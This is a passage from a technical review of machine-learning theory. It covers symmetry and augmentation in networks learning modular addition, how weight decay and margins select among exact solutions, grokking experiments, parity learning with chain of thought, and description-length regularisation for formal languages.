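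Wang and Wang convert this average result into a guarantee that the error is below ε with probability 1 − δ. According to their theorem, the required number of samples is of the order

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{|G|\,\varepsilon^{\,1+1/(\theta(\kappa+1))}},\ \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

where κ and θ describe how smooth the functions are. Take the group of 97 shifts in the third row of the table, with ε = δ = 0.01 and κ = θ = 1, and leave out all constants. The first term is about 10 and the second about 46,000. Without any symmetry the first term would be 1,000, still far below the second, so the symmetry makes no difference to the bound. And 46,000 is almost five times the number of cells in the whole table.

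This isn't specific to the chosen numbers. Wang and Wang point out that for continuous targets the requirement grows like 1/ε². This growth comes from the second term, which doesn't contain |G|, so the saving disappears from their bound once ε is small.

The second term, though, comes from the method of proof and isn't a real requirement of learning. Wang and Wang obtain it from a general inequality that bounds how far the error can stray from its average. Markov's inequality is cruder but keeps the factor |G|, since it shows that an error averaging at most δε exceeds ε with probability at most δ. In the example this gives about 10,000 samples with the symmetry and a million without it. The proof shows only that the number of samples in the theorem is enough, so the theorem's claim to give the exact order of growth is too strong.

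Neither version is very informative about addition tables. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theory covers smooth functions on a continuous space with noisy labels, whereas a table has separate cells and no noise. The group in the bound also acts on the data, while the rotations in Theorem 4.2 act on the weights. Wang and Wang write that learning with enough data guarantees separate potentials and convergence, but the bound does not establish that connection.

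### Showing the symmetry through examples

A designer can also train on transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation) instead of changing the architecture. For modular addition, all the shifts of a single pair make up the complete table, so augmentation adds nothing if the network already trains on the full table. Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove more generally that, for infinitely wide networks, plain and augmented training follow the same path when the data have the symmetry.

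Using only some of the transformations takes less computation but makes the symmetry less exact. *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that, for certain classical estimators, a small random subset of the group is enough on average to get the full statistical benefit, but exact invariance requires the whole group if the set of possible functions is rich enough. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) finds a similar gap in a more abstract setting, where the work needed can grow in proportion to |G| for exact symmetry but only like log |G| for approximate symmetry. For the 9,409 shifts at d = 97, the natural logarithm is about 9.

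In *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026), the remaining error falls as one over the square root of the number of random copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies. A network with approximate symmetry may still rank the right answer first in every cell, but one that reaches zero loss on the full table must be exactly symmetric.

### Whether training preserves the symmetry

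Most of these theorems assume gradient flow, but most networks train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), Adam's step respects a symmetry only if the symmetry just reorders the weights. Shifts reorder the entries of the weight lists when each number enters the network as a bare symbol, so Adam keeps the unwanted potentials at 0 in an infinitely wide network trained on the full table. The equation for the wanted potentials doesn't carry over, since Adam doesn't follow the gradient. Adam generally breaks rotational symmetry, because rotations mix weights instead of reordering them.

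Networks that process three-dimensional objects use rotations, and whether the symmetry survives training depends on how the designer builds it in. In *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, Hongbo Wang (2026) compared two ways of fitting a small linear map that commutes with rotations, using noisy data. In the first, no setting of the weights could break the symmetry, so the map stayed exactly equivariant under both Adam and stochastic gradient descent. The second was an ordinary matrix that started out equivariant but drifted away by 0.015 under Adam and 0.005 under stochastic gradient descent. In a larger model of point clouds with the symmetry built in, the equivariance error after training was at most a few millionths with each of three optimisers, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary network.

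Even the ordinary matrix would have stayed equivariant under exact gradient flow on fully augmented data. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) restates this result but adds that, for a broad class of losses, a finite symmetry of the data creates no new conserved quantities in networks that don't already have the symmetry. Symmetric data therefore provides no such guarantee for a network with an ordinary random start.

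In *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, Lau and Su (2026) propose matching the optimizer to the symmetries of each type of layer. Muon fits ordinary weight matrices because rotating the gradient matrix rotates Muon's step in the same way. In pre-training runs with several kinds of language model, their matched updates consistently gave a lower final validation loss than AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The gains were modest for the smallest dense model and larger for the next size up. These symmetries concern how a network stores its weights, so the result is about efficient training and gives no evidence that the models learn exact rules.

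Respecting the symmetry at every step isn't always an advantage either. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes PolarAdamW, an optimizer for equivariant networks that gives up Muon's symmetry to adapt the step for each weight.

### When the symmetry is wrong

Subtraction shows how an unsuitable symmetry can limit a network. Suppose the network is built so that swapping the inputs never changes its output, for example by giving both inputs one shared weight list. Modulo 5, 2 − 4 is 3 and 4 − 2 is 2, but the network has to give the same output for both. Under squared loss, its best option is to split the target evenly between 3 and 2. The loss then can't fall below 0.4, half the loss of an untrained network with zero output, and at most 15 of the 25 answers can be right. Imposing the full shift symmetry of addition spreads the target evenly over all five answers, so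 even the best network learns nothing.

Maass Martínez and Fontbona prove the general form of this for squared loss and inputs whose distribution has the symmetry. Training with augmentation, or averaging the network's outputs over the group, then approximates the symmetrised version of the target, even if the target itself lacks the symmetry. More data or neurons can't remove the resulting error. In their experiments with such a target, networks that started with strictly symmetric neurons kept them when trained with augmentation, but under ordinary training they soon lost the symmetry as they fit the target better.

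Even a correct symmetry doesn't make a network accurate. Hongbo Wang trained models to predict the motion of objects seen from a limited range of angles, then tested them on other orientations. For three-dimensional point clouds, the equivariant model's error was the same at every orientation, while an ordinary network's error grew about 17-fold in the median run. But the equivariant model's error was about 0.23, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. The symmetry made the model as accurate at new angles as at familiar ones, but no more accurate overall. At the familiar angles, the ordinary network was often just as accurate.

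Training the ordinary network on examples rotated through the whole group closed most of the gap, leaving its error at new orientations between 1.06 and 1.46 times its error at familiar angles. Wang also tried to learn the symmetry from examples. The method searched for transformations that commute with a system the model could query, then rewarded an unconstrained network for respecting them. This removed 54 per cent of the network's excess error at new orientations.

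Real systems are often only approximately symmetric. When Wang broke the rotational symmetry of the simulated world, the equivariant model's error at new orientations rose but stayed below that of the ordinary network, even when the symmetry was more than half broken. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) describes a common compromise, an architecture that favours the symmetry without enforcing it. If a rule has to hold in every cell, this compromise removes the guarantee that a network that succeeds on one cell will succeed on the others.

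## How weight decay and margin choose among exact solutions

The lookup table and the single-frequency solutions both respect the shift symmetry and have zero loss on the full table. They differ in the size of their weights, which matters once training includes weight decay.

### What an exact solution costs

Suppose q neurons share the work at one frequency and all their coefficients have the same size. Their products abc must add up to 1, so each product is 1/q and each coefficient has size q^(−1/3). The block has 3q coefficients, so its total squared weight is

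$$3q\cdot q^{-2/3}=3q^{1/3}.$$

In the lookup table, all d² neurons work at every frequency, which gives 3d^(2/3) per frequency.

| Solution | Neurons at each frequency | Squared weight per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Block of four | 4 | 4.76 |
| Block of six | 6 | 5.45 |
| Lookup table, d = 23 | 529 | 24.3 |
| Lookup table, d = 127 | 16,129 | 75.8 |

Spreading the computation over more neurons raises the weight-decay penalty, because a neuron's output is a product of three weights while the penalty depends on their squares. Halving all three weights divides the output by eight but the penalty only by four. This helps explain why so few of the 512 neurons in Tian's trained networks stay active. If all 512 contributed equally at d = 23, each frequency would have about 46 neurons and a penalty of 10.8, twice that of a block of six.

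Weight decay also widens existing gaps between neurons. Suppose a wanted potential is slightly below 1, so that the error pushes it up with strength s, and let λ be the strength of the decay. A neuron whose three coefficients all have size z then follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=s z^2-\lambda z.$$

A neuron grows if z is above λ/s and shrinks if z is below. Large neurons therefore replace small ones, until removing another neuron would leave unwanted potentials that raise the loss.

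By this count a block of four has the lowest total, but it is not an exact solution alone. The extra output weights that cancel its leftover also count. If a single block of six does all the cancelling, these weights add 0.91 for each frequency they correct. This raises the total for a block of four to 5.67, more than for a block of six. So the mixed solution with 2d neurons, the fewest of any solution Tian constructs, does not have the smallest weights.

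Sharing the correction among n blocks of six reduces its cost to 0.91/n per frequency. With F = (d−1)/2 frequencies, the total is

$$4.76F+0.69\,n+0.91\,\frac{F-n}{n},$$

which is lowest when n is about 1.15√F. That gives roughly four blocks of six at d = 23, seven at d = 71 and nine at d = 127. Tian's trained networks have about six, nine and ten. This estimate isn't in Tian's paper, and it assumes coefficients of equal size, but it suggests that the surplus blocks of six are there because they keep the weights small. (Both of the six-neuron types in the earlier table of trained blocks can share the correction, including those listed as "other".)

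### Paths along which the loss stays at zero

Tian approaches the preference for small solutions through the algebra. Theorem 5 concerns two exact solutions, z′ and a larger one z, where z is the product of z′ and some other network y. It states that a path of zero loss connects z to z′, once z′ has enough silent neurons added to match the width of z. To construct the path, Tian gradually changes y into a single neuron with all coefficients equal to 1, while keeping its wanted potentials at 1. The unwanted potentials stay at zero because they are zero in z′. (The proof therefore doesn't cover solutions whose unwanted potentials only cancel in the sum.)

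For example, let y consist of two neurons with coefficients of sizes x₁ and x₂, where x₁³ + x₂³ = 1. If the sizes are equal, the squared weight of y is 3.78 per frequency. The squared weight falls steadily to 3 as one neuron grows and the other shrinks to zero, so weight decay pushes the network along this path. Tian concludes that training with weight decay prefers solutions with fewer neurons.

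The theorem doesn't show that training follows such a path. It also applies only when one solution is a multiple of the other, and Tian leaves it to future work to connect the lookup table to a smaller solution.

In a wider network, such a path is easy to write down. Place a lookup table and a Fourier solution made of blocks of six side by side, which takes 595 neurons at d = 23. Multiply the coefficients of the first by (1−t)^(1/3) and those of the second by t^(1/3). Every potential is then a weighted average of two correct values, so the loss stays at zero as t goes from 0 to 1. The squared weight per frequency is

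$$3d^{2/3}(1-t)^{2/3}+5.45\,t^{2/3}.$$

The weight penalty rises at first and begins to fall only when t reaches about 6/d², or 1.1 per cent at d = 23. At that point, the coefficients of the Fourier neurons are as large as those of the memorising neurons. Below it, weight decay pulls the network back to the lookup table, even though a path of zero loss leads to a solution less than a quarter the size. Something other than weight decay, such as the error signal that shapes the hidden neurons early in training, has to raise t to that point.

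Which solution weight decay favours also depends on the size of the training set. The penalty on a lookup table that stores only the training pairs grows roughly in proportion to their number, while the penalty on the Fourier solution stays the same. By the figures above, memorising has the smaller penalty if the network sees less than about a fifth of the table at d = 23, or a fifteenth at d = 127.

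### Stronger decay, and collapse

Tian also repeated the training runs with different strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay shifted the blocks towards fewer neurons, until all the model's weights collapsed to zero. Networks with 256 to 2,048 neurons gave similar results.

The cost formula suggests why the collapse should be sudden. If a whole solution shrinks in proportion, so that each wanted potential falls from 1 to ρ, the loss and the penalty at one frequency add up to

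$$(1-\rho)^2+\kappa\,\rho^{2/3},$$

up to a constant factor, where κ is proportional to the weight decay and to q^(1/3). As κ increases, the best nonzero ρ slides down from 1. At κ = 1.42 it has reached 1/4, and beyond that the only minimum is at zero. At d = 23, κ is 4.5 times as large for the lookup table as for blocks of six. Over a range of decay strengths, then, the lookup table can't survive but the Fourier solution can.

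### Margins and the direction of the weights

Training with the squared loss can reach zero loss and stop. With cross-entropy and no weight decay, the weights grow indefinitely, so the question is which direction they grow in.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved in 2019 that, for a large class of networks, gradient flow favours weight directions with a large margin. The margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer's score exceeds any wrong answer's on the training data, with the weights scaled to a fixed size. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a factor multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that factor (the third power in the two-layer squaring network). Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases. Any limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem, and Ziwei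 Ji and Matus Telgarsky proved a year later that the direction converges.

The lookup table is a stationary point, so the convergence theorems alone don't rule it out, even though its margin at d = 23 is 9.4 times smaller than that of the six-neuron blocks. It is stationary because, in the full table, it gives every right answer the same lead over every rival, and because all its coefficients have the same size and matching angles, a small change in direction has no first-order effect on the average lead.

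Morwani and colleagues solved the harder problem of finding the global maximum, but for an unusual measure of size. Their L₂,₃ norm takes the length of each neuron's list of weights, cubes it, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root. They first averaged the lead over all pairs and all wrong answers. For one neuron with Fourier coefficients û, v̂ and ŵ, modulo a prime p, this average is

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

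For a neuron of fixed length, the sum is largest when all the weight is at a single frequency. Such neurons can be combined into a network in which every right answer has the same lead over every wrong answer. The average lead and the smallest lead are then equal, so the network also maximises the margin. With at least 4(p−1) neurons, every network with the maximum margin consists of single-frequency neurons and uses every frequency at least once.

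A second theorem covers groups whose irreducible representations are real, under a condition that holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. Each neuron then uses one representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears in the network. For groups that don't meet the condition, some representations may be missing.

### Which norm training controls

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights, which is the square of the L₂ norm, and Lyu and Li's theorem uses the same norm. Splitting one neuron into eight copies with half-sized weights doubles the sum of squares but leaves the output and the L₂,₃ norm unchanged. So although the L₂,₃ norm explains why neurons have a single frequency, it doesn't favour four neurons over four hundred.

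The number of frequencies that gives the larger margin also depends on the norm. At d = 23, blocks of six at three frequencies (1, 5 and 8) have an L₂ margin 18 per cent larger than blocks at all 11. Under L₂,₃, the full set has the larger margin. So the conclusion that every frequency must appear doesn't carry over to ordinary weight decay. But the cross-entropy networks that He and colleagues trained at modulus 23 used all 11 frequencies. These networks had ReLU neurons, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the random starting weights determined the frequencies before the margin could affect them.

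Morwani and colleagues' experiments show a smaller gap between the norms. When they trained squaring networks with an L₂,₃ penalty, almost all of each neuron's squared input weight ended up at one frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary L₂ penalty, the share was around 90 per cent. They write that training doesn't reach solutions without sparse frequencies because those solutions have a lower margin, but this is more than they prove. To link margins to training, they cite a proof that the margin of the best possible weights approaches the maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero. That proof doesn't show whether gradient descent finds those weights.

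### Grokking as a slow loss of weight

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives the simplest example of weight decay turning a memorised answer into a rule. It trains the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1. Within about ten steps the weights are close to (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm, which adds any two numbers correctly.

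Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* for homogeneous networks with large starting weights, of scale α, and a small weight decay λ. The network first fits the data in the kernel regime. Weight decay shrinks the weights like αe^(−λt), so they reach ordinary size after about (log α)/λ. Around then, the network leaves the kernel regime and moves toward a stationary point of the smallest-norm or largest-margin problem. Whether the late solution generalises better than the early one depends on the data, and the paper gives examples in which it generalises worse.

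For modular addition, Mohamadi and colleagues proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that a network in the kernel regime needs a fixed share of all pairs to generalise, however large the modulus. Two-layer networks with squaring activations that fit the training pairs with small weights need a share that shrinks as the modulus grows. Weight size here means the largest single weight, a third norm that ordinary weight decay controls only indirectly.

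### Holding the norm fixed

If grokking requires the weights to shrink, fixing their total size should prevent it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this on addition modulo 59, with 40 per cent of the table for training. Left alone, their two-layer networks grokked when the norm (the root of the sum of squared weights) had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training but rescaled all weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value:

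| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 times 54.6 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 times 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 times 54.6 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 times 54.6 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every norm, so grokking does not require a particular one, but each 10 per cent increase in the norm roughly doubled the time it took. At the highest norm, none of the 16 networks grokked within 20,000 steps, and stopping there would have made it look as if large weights prevent grokking. Increasing the learning rate eightfold only about halved the time. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

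The experiment kept weight decay switched on, but decay shrinks all the weight matrices by the same factor and the rescaling immediately undoes this. With the norm fixed, larger scores have to come from a solution that produces them more efficiently from the same norm, as on the path from the lookup table to the Fourier solution. The long waits at high norms may arise because large weights produce large scores, which make the loss on the training pairs and its gradient very small. Truong and colleagues don't derive the exponential law from theory.

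In an attention model, the same increase from 0.85 to 1.15 times the natural norm raised the median wait from 718 steps to 73,966. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales the activations, reduced the effect of a fixed norm to a factor of about two at most. With LayerNorm, the size of the earlier weights has little influence on the scores, so penalising or fixing it has much less effect.

*Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) tested a constraint on transformers learning addition modulo 97. It fixes every singular value of the attention's query and key matrices at 1, so weight decay can't shrink them, and leaves the other weights unconstrained. Over the last 5,000 of 20,000 epochs, two runs of the ordinary network had average accuracies of 0.55 and 0.83, and the constrained network fell in between. With so few runs and such a wide spread, the results show no clear benefit or harm from the constraint.

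### Hidden vectors on a sphere

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, constrained the activations instead, rescaling a transformer's internal vectors to length 1 after every operation. The output weight vectors also had length 1, so each score was a cosine multiplied by 10. On addition and multiplication modulo 113, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs then rose together, without a separate memorisation phase. With the same constraint, networks learning to combine shuffles of five objects fitted the training data but did not generalise within the time allowed. Yildirim concludes that the geometry has to suit the task.

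This design changes several things at once. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, separated them in a study with 960 runs. For addition modulo 113, they tested every combination of four changes, ten times each: rescaled hidden vectors, output weights of length 1, scores multiplied by 10, and weight decay. A run counted as a success if accuracy on unseen pairs passed 95 per cent within 50,000 epochs. With weight decay on, the mean times to success were:

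| Output weights | Score factor | Ordinary hidden vectors | Hidden vectors of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 |
| Free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Length 1 | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Length 1 | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

Rescaling made training 8 to 37 times faster, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Without weight decay, networks with rescaled hidden vectors never succeeded unless the output weights were constrained too. Hampton and colleagues point out that rescaling also limits the size of the scores, so they can't tell whether the sphere or the smaller scores caused the speed-up. Limited scores would be a natural explanation, since the network then can't push its training loss towards zero by making its weights larger.

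The full design, which also starts some of the number vectors as waves, was less reliable elsewhere. It succeeded in all ten runs for multiplication modulo 113 but in only one of ten for subtraction and none for addition modulo 59. It failed in every run with 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers, depths at which ordinary networks still succeeded. With two layers, all 25 runs passed 95 per cent, but only 20 were still above it at epoch 50,000, compared with 23 of 25 for the ordinary network.

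### Grokking without weight decay

Grokking can occur without weight decay. In the same study, the full spherical design with one layer and no decay generalised in all 25 runs, after 768 epochs on average, while the ordinary network with decay generalised in 8 of 25. The million-step run by Power and colleagues also used no decay, and its architecture had no spherical constraint.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained with Adam and no weight decay learned modular addition and subtraction while their weight norm rose throughout training. But the researchers trained these networks to imitate one that had already grokked, so its outputs may have supplied information that the networks would otherwise have needed weight decay to learn. In He and colleagues' experiment, the weight norm was still growing when the loss on unseen pairs first fell sharply, even with a strong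 weight decay of 2.0.

A growing norm is consistent with the margin theory, which predicts that the weights will grow under cross-entropy and specifies only their direction. But it is evidence against the simpler claim that networks generalise because their weights get smaller.

Weight decay isn't always enough for grokking, either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares learning rules for modular addition over 15,000 epochs. Networks trained by standard backpropagation grokked. Those trained with sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, fitted the training pairs but stayed near zero accuracy on the rest. The same happened with feedback alignment, which sends the error back through fixed random weights. The proposed explanation is that weight decay normally removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs, but an update that isn't a true gradient can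 keep rebuilding it. In nine configurations with three runs each, how much of this part remained at the end of training separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't, without overlap.

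## Rules that gradient descent does not reach

Modular addition suits gradient descent because the answer depends on only two inputs and a researcher can train the network on every cell of the finite table. On tasks without these advantages, training often fails to reach the rule, even when the network could represent it exactly. Sometimes the rule has the lowest loss, but the gradient provides almost no information about how to reach it. In other cases, a different network scores better on the training objective, or the data fit several rules equally well.

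### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is hard to find. Each input is a list of n bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of the bits at k fixed positions, which are hidden from the learner. This is equivalent to adding k bits modulo 2 and ignoring the other n − k.

If the secret parity on four bits uses positions 1 and 3, a learner that guesses positions 1 and 2 gets exactly half of the 16 inputs right, as does one that guesses 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 4. A guess that is one position off does no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. In mathematical terms, different parities are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all inputs.

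Orthogonality also weakens the gradient. With squared loss, the secret affects the gradient only through the average of the label times the slope of the network's output. For any one weight, this slope is a function of the input, and its squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most its mean square. With N possible secrets, the average squared correlation is therefore at most 1/N of that mean square. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on this bound, which dates from 2017. For 64 bits and a secret of 32 positions, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The square root of N is more than a billion, so the secret's effect on the gradient is typically less than a billionth of its largest possible size.

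Computer scientists turn this into a lower bound with the statistical query model, in which a learner can ask only for averages over the data and gets slightly inaccurate answers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries to find k secret bits among n if the inaccuracy stays constant. Yet a small dataset contains enough information to identify the secret bits. If three of 50 bits are secret, there are 19,600 possibilities, and about two dozen examples almost always rule out all but one.

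When the labels contain no noise, Gaussian elimination finds the secret quickly by treating each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solving the system. It combines individual examples, whereas a gradient only averages over them.

Kim and Suzuki's lower bound for finite datasets assumes that the secret covers a fixed fraction of the bits and that an adversary chooses the small errors in the gradient. They also cite a 2020 result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, which implies that stochastic gradient descent can escape the bound if training can manipulate individual examples.

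### Progress behind a flat loss curve

Gradient descent can learn the parity of a few unknown bits in a longer input. Barak and colleagues trained 15 types of network on parities of two to four bits among 10, 20 or 30 input bits. For every combination of network, task and batch size, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tested. The loss usually stayed flat for most of the run and then dropped suddenly.

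This is probably not blind search, although it resembles a blind search that eventually succeeds by chance. Blind search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times, even with different training examples.

The first gradient step can separate the secret positions from the rest even in a single neuron, which can't compute parity. Suppose a ReLU neuron has five inputs and all weights equal to 1, the secret is positions 1 and 2, and the loss is minus the label times the output. One gradient step, averaged over all 32 input combinations, raises the first two weights by 3/16 of the step size and lowers the other three by 1/16.

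Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. For n bits and a secret of k bits, the gap shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows like n^(k−1). With 31 bits and a secret of four, the two movements are about 0.0025 and 0.0003 of the step size, and a batch needs roughly 80,000 examples before its sampling noise is as small as the larger movement.

Training can also accumulate the signal over many small batches. The researchers found that the weights' distance from their starting values grew steadily while the loss and accuracy were flat. For an idealised network that multiplies k linear functions, they proved that the error rate under gradient flow is at least 49 per cent for almost all of the training time.

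The theorem for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks requires batches of around n^k examples and starting weights of +1 or −1, but the experiments also succeeded with one example at a time and with other starting weights. These successes don't contradict the lower bounds, because for larger n the training time grew faster than the power law fitted to small cases.

Unlike parity, modular addition has low degree, meaning that its rule multiplies only a few inputs together. The wanted potentials in Tian's network are built from products of three weights, but adding 32 numbers the same way would take products of 33. If each weight is 0.1, a product of three weights is 0.001 and a product of 33 is 10⁻³³.

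### What intermediate answers change

A parity of 32 bits can be computed with 31 multiplications of two factors each. Kim and Suzuki arrange these multiplications as a tree. The first level multiplies the secret bits in pairs, the next multiplies those results in pairs, and so on up to the final answer. They train a one-layer transformer to produce all 31 results in order, which is a simple form of chain of thought.

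The transformer's attention averages earlier values, and training only has to learn which ones. A fixed function then turns the average of two bits into their product. The average is 1 or −1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ, so the function maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1.

This makes the search much smaller. Even for the last multiplication, there are only 94 earlier values, which form 4,371 possible pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible secrets. The right pair also stands out in the gradient, because multiplying its two values by the target for that step gives 1 on every example, while the same product for an unrelated pair averages nearly zero.

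Kim and Suzuki prove that one large gradient step is enough with teacher forcing, where the network receives the correct earlier results at every step. The number of examples has to grow slightly faster than the square of the number of bits. Without teacher forcing, they prove that training succeeds in about log₂ k steps with a filter that blanks out later results until the earlier ones are informative.

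They also compared four training methods on 100,000 examples with 64 bits. For a secret of 32 positions:

- A network trained only on the final answer learned nothing. Its attention stayed nearly uniform and its loss remained at 0.5.
- Training on the intermediate results without teacher forcing or the filter lowered the intermediate loss, but the final answers never improved.
- Teacher forcing solved the task.
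- The filter also solved it, one level of the tree at a time.

In these experiments the researchers provided the multiplication function and the decomposition, and the intermediate answers depend on the secret. The results show that gradient descent can assemble a high-degree rule from pieces of degree two, but not how a network could discover those pieces from final answers alone.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) extends this line of work to strings of a's and b's, where the task is to tell whether the number of b's is even (parity). It proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to do this with chain of thought and teacher forcing. It also describes how a transformer trained on an easier task, which comes down to checking whether the first and last letters match, can solve parity without further training. Comparing two letters gives the parity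 of two bits, so applying the network repeatedly builds up the parity of the whole string.

### Exact networks that are not minima

Parity on the full set of inputs is at least a minimum of the loss, so a training run that reached the rule would stay there. Some other rules are not minima. Researchers test for this by building an exact network by hand and checking whether a different network has a lower value of the training objective.

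*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) presents an LSTM for the language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by equally many b's. An LSTM is a network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. In this one, a memory cell goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, and the string should end when the cell returns to 0. The network outputs the right probability for every next symbol, for strings of any length.

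They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one, whose training strings had at most 21 a's, was correct up to n = 72. It had developed a counter, but the count drifted, and at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few.

The researchers computed the loss on a grid of points around the exact network, along two random directions in weight space, without retraining it. With a penalty on the absolute weights (L1) or the squared weights (L2), the network with the lowest loss on the grid was a different, less accurate one.

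The strength of the penalties partly explains this result. The hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its memory stable. Even with the weakest L2 penalty tested, the total loss in the region around it never falls below about 37,000, while the prediction error contributes only 0.36. Almost any network with smaller weights would therefore have a lower total loss.

Even a weaker penalty would move the weights towards zero, because at a minimum of the prediction error the slope of the error is zero but the slope of the penalty is not. This does little harm in modular addition, where weight decay keeps the wanted potentials slightly below 1 but the right answer still scores highest in every cell. In a counter, however, small errors accumulate. If the memory keeps 99 per cent of its value at each step, the first "a" in a string counts as only 0.37 instead of 1 after 100 steps.

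The random choice of training strings has a similar effect without any penalty. In this language the correct probability of stopping after each a is 0.3, but in a sample of 1,000 strings the observed frequency is typically off by about 0.01. A network that matches the sample has a lower training loss than the exact one. Training on the full table for modular addition avoids this problem because the answers aren't random.

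### Penalising description length

Lan and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalties with the minimum description length principle, which minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode the network and to encode the data with the network's help. Each weight is encoded as a fraction. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits and 1117/50,000 takes 57, but an L2 penalty would be lower for the second because it is much smaller. With the new objective, the hand-built LSTM had the lowest value in the region they examined.

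In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) restarted the search from exact networks for six small languages. They mainly used evolution rather than gradient descent, because the length of a fraction has no useful gradient. A program mutated networks for up to 25,000 generations and kept those with the best score.

The networks selected under the description-length objective came within about 2 per cent of the best possible test score on all six languages. The gap reached 21 per cent with an L2 penalty and 39 per cent with no penalty. When evolution could change only the weights, every method stayed within 1.3 per cent of the best possible score on the three simplest languages, but the contrast remained on the harder ones. For a miniature version of English, the gap was 39 per cent with an L2 penalty and less than 1 per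 cent with the description-length objective.

Gradient descent could run on only three of the languages, because the exact networks for the others contain steps without a slope. Starting from the exact weights, Abudy and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs and measured how far the test score was above the optimum:

| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
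| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matched brackets | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every entry got worse, as the researchers predicted, but by at most 0.2 percentage points without an L1 or L2 penalty. They tried each penalty at only one strength, a strong one, and list a single random seed.

The score is also a poor test of whether the counter still works. It weights strings by their probability, and strings with more than 21 a's make up only 0.06 per cent of the total. Under the scoring rules, giving zero probability to one correct symbol in each of these strings would raise the score by about 0.6 per cent. A network could therefore lose the ability to count beyond its training data and still have a gap as small as those in the first row.

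The new objective doesn't always favour exact networks either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, the hand-built network takes 579 bits and the training data another 2,122, for a total of 2,701. Evolution found a network with a total of 2,457 bits, but its test score was 2 per cent worse than the optimum. With this amount of data, the shorter network saved more bits than its few errors added. A larger dataset would shift the balance towards accuracy.

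Still, minimizing description length has produced exact networks. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small networks with this objective on several formal languages and on addition, and proved that some of them are correct for strings of any length. Both the objective and the search method differed from ordinary training, and the approach is hard to scale up without gradients.

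### The lowest-degree rule

If the data leave out part of the task, several rules can fit them perfectly. The smallest example is addition modulo 2 with one blank. Written with +1 and −1, the answer is the product x₁x₂. Suppose that training never includes the case where both inputs are −1. On the other three cases, the function

$$x_1+x_2-1$$

gives the same answers. In the missing case it gives −3 instead of 1.

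*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) found that training tends to pick the min-degree interpolator. Any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, and the degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Among all functions that fit the training data, the min-degree interpolator has the least weight on the highest-degree products, then on the next highest, and so on.

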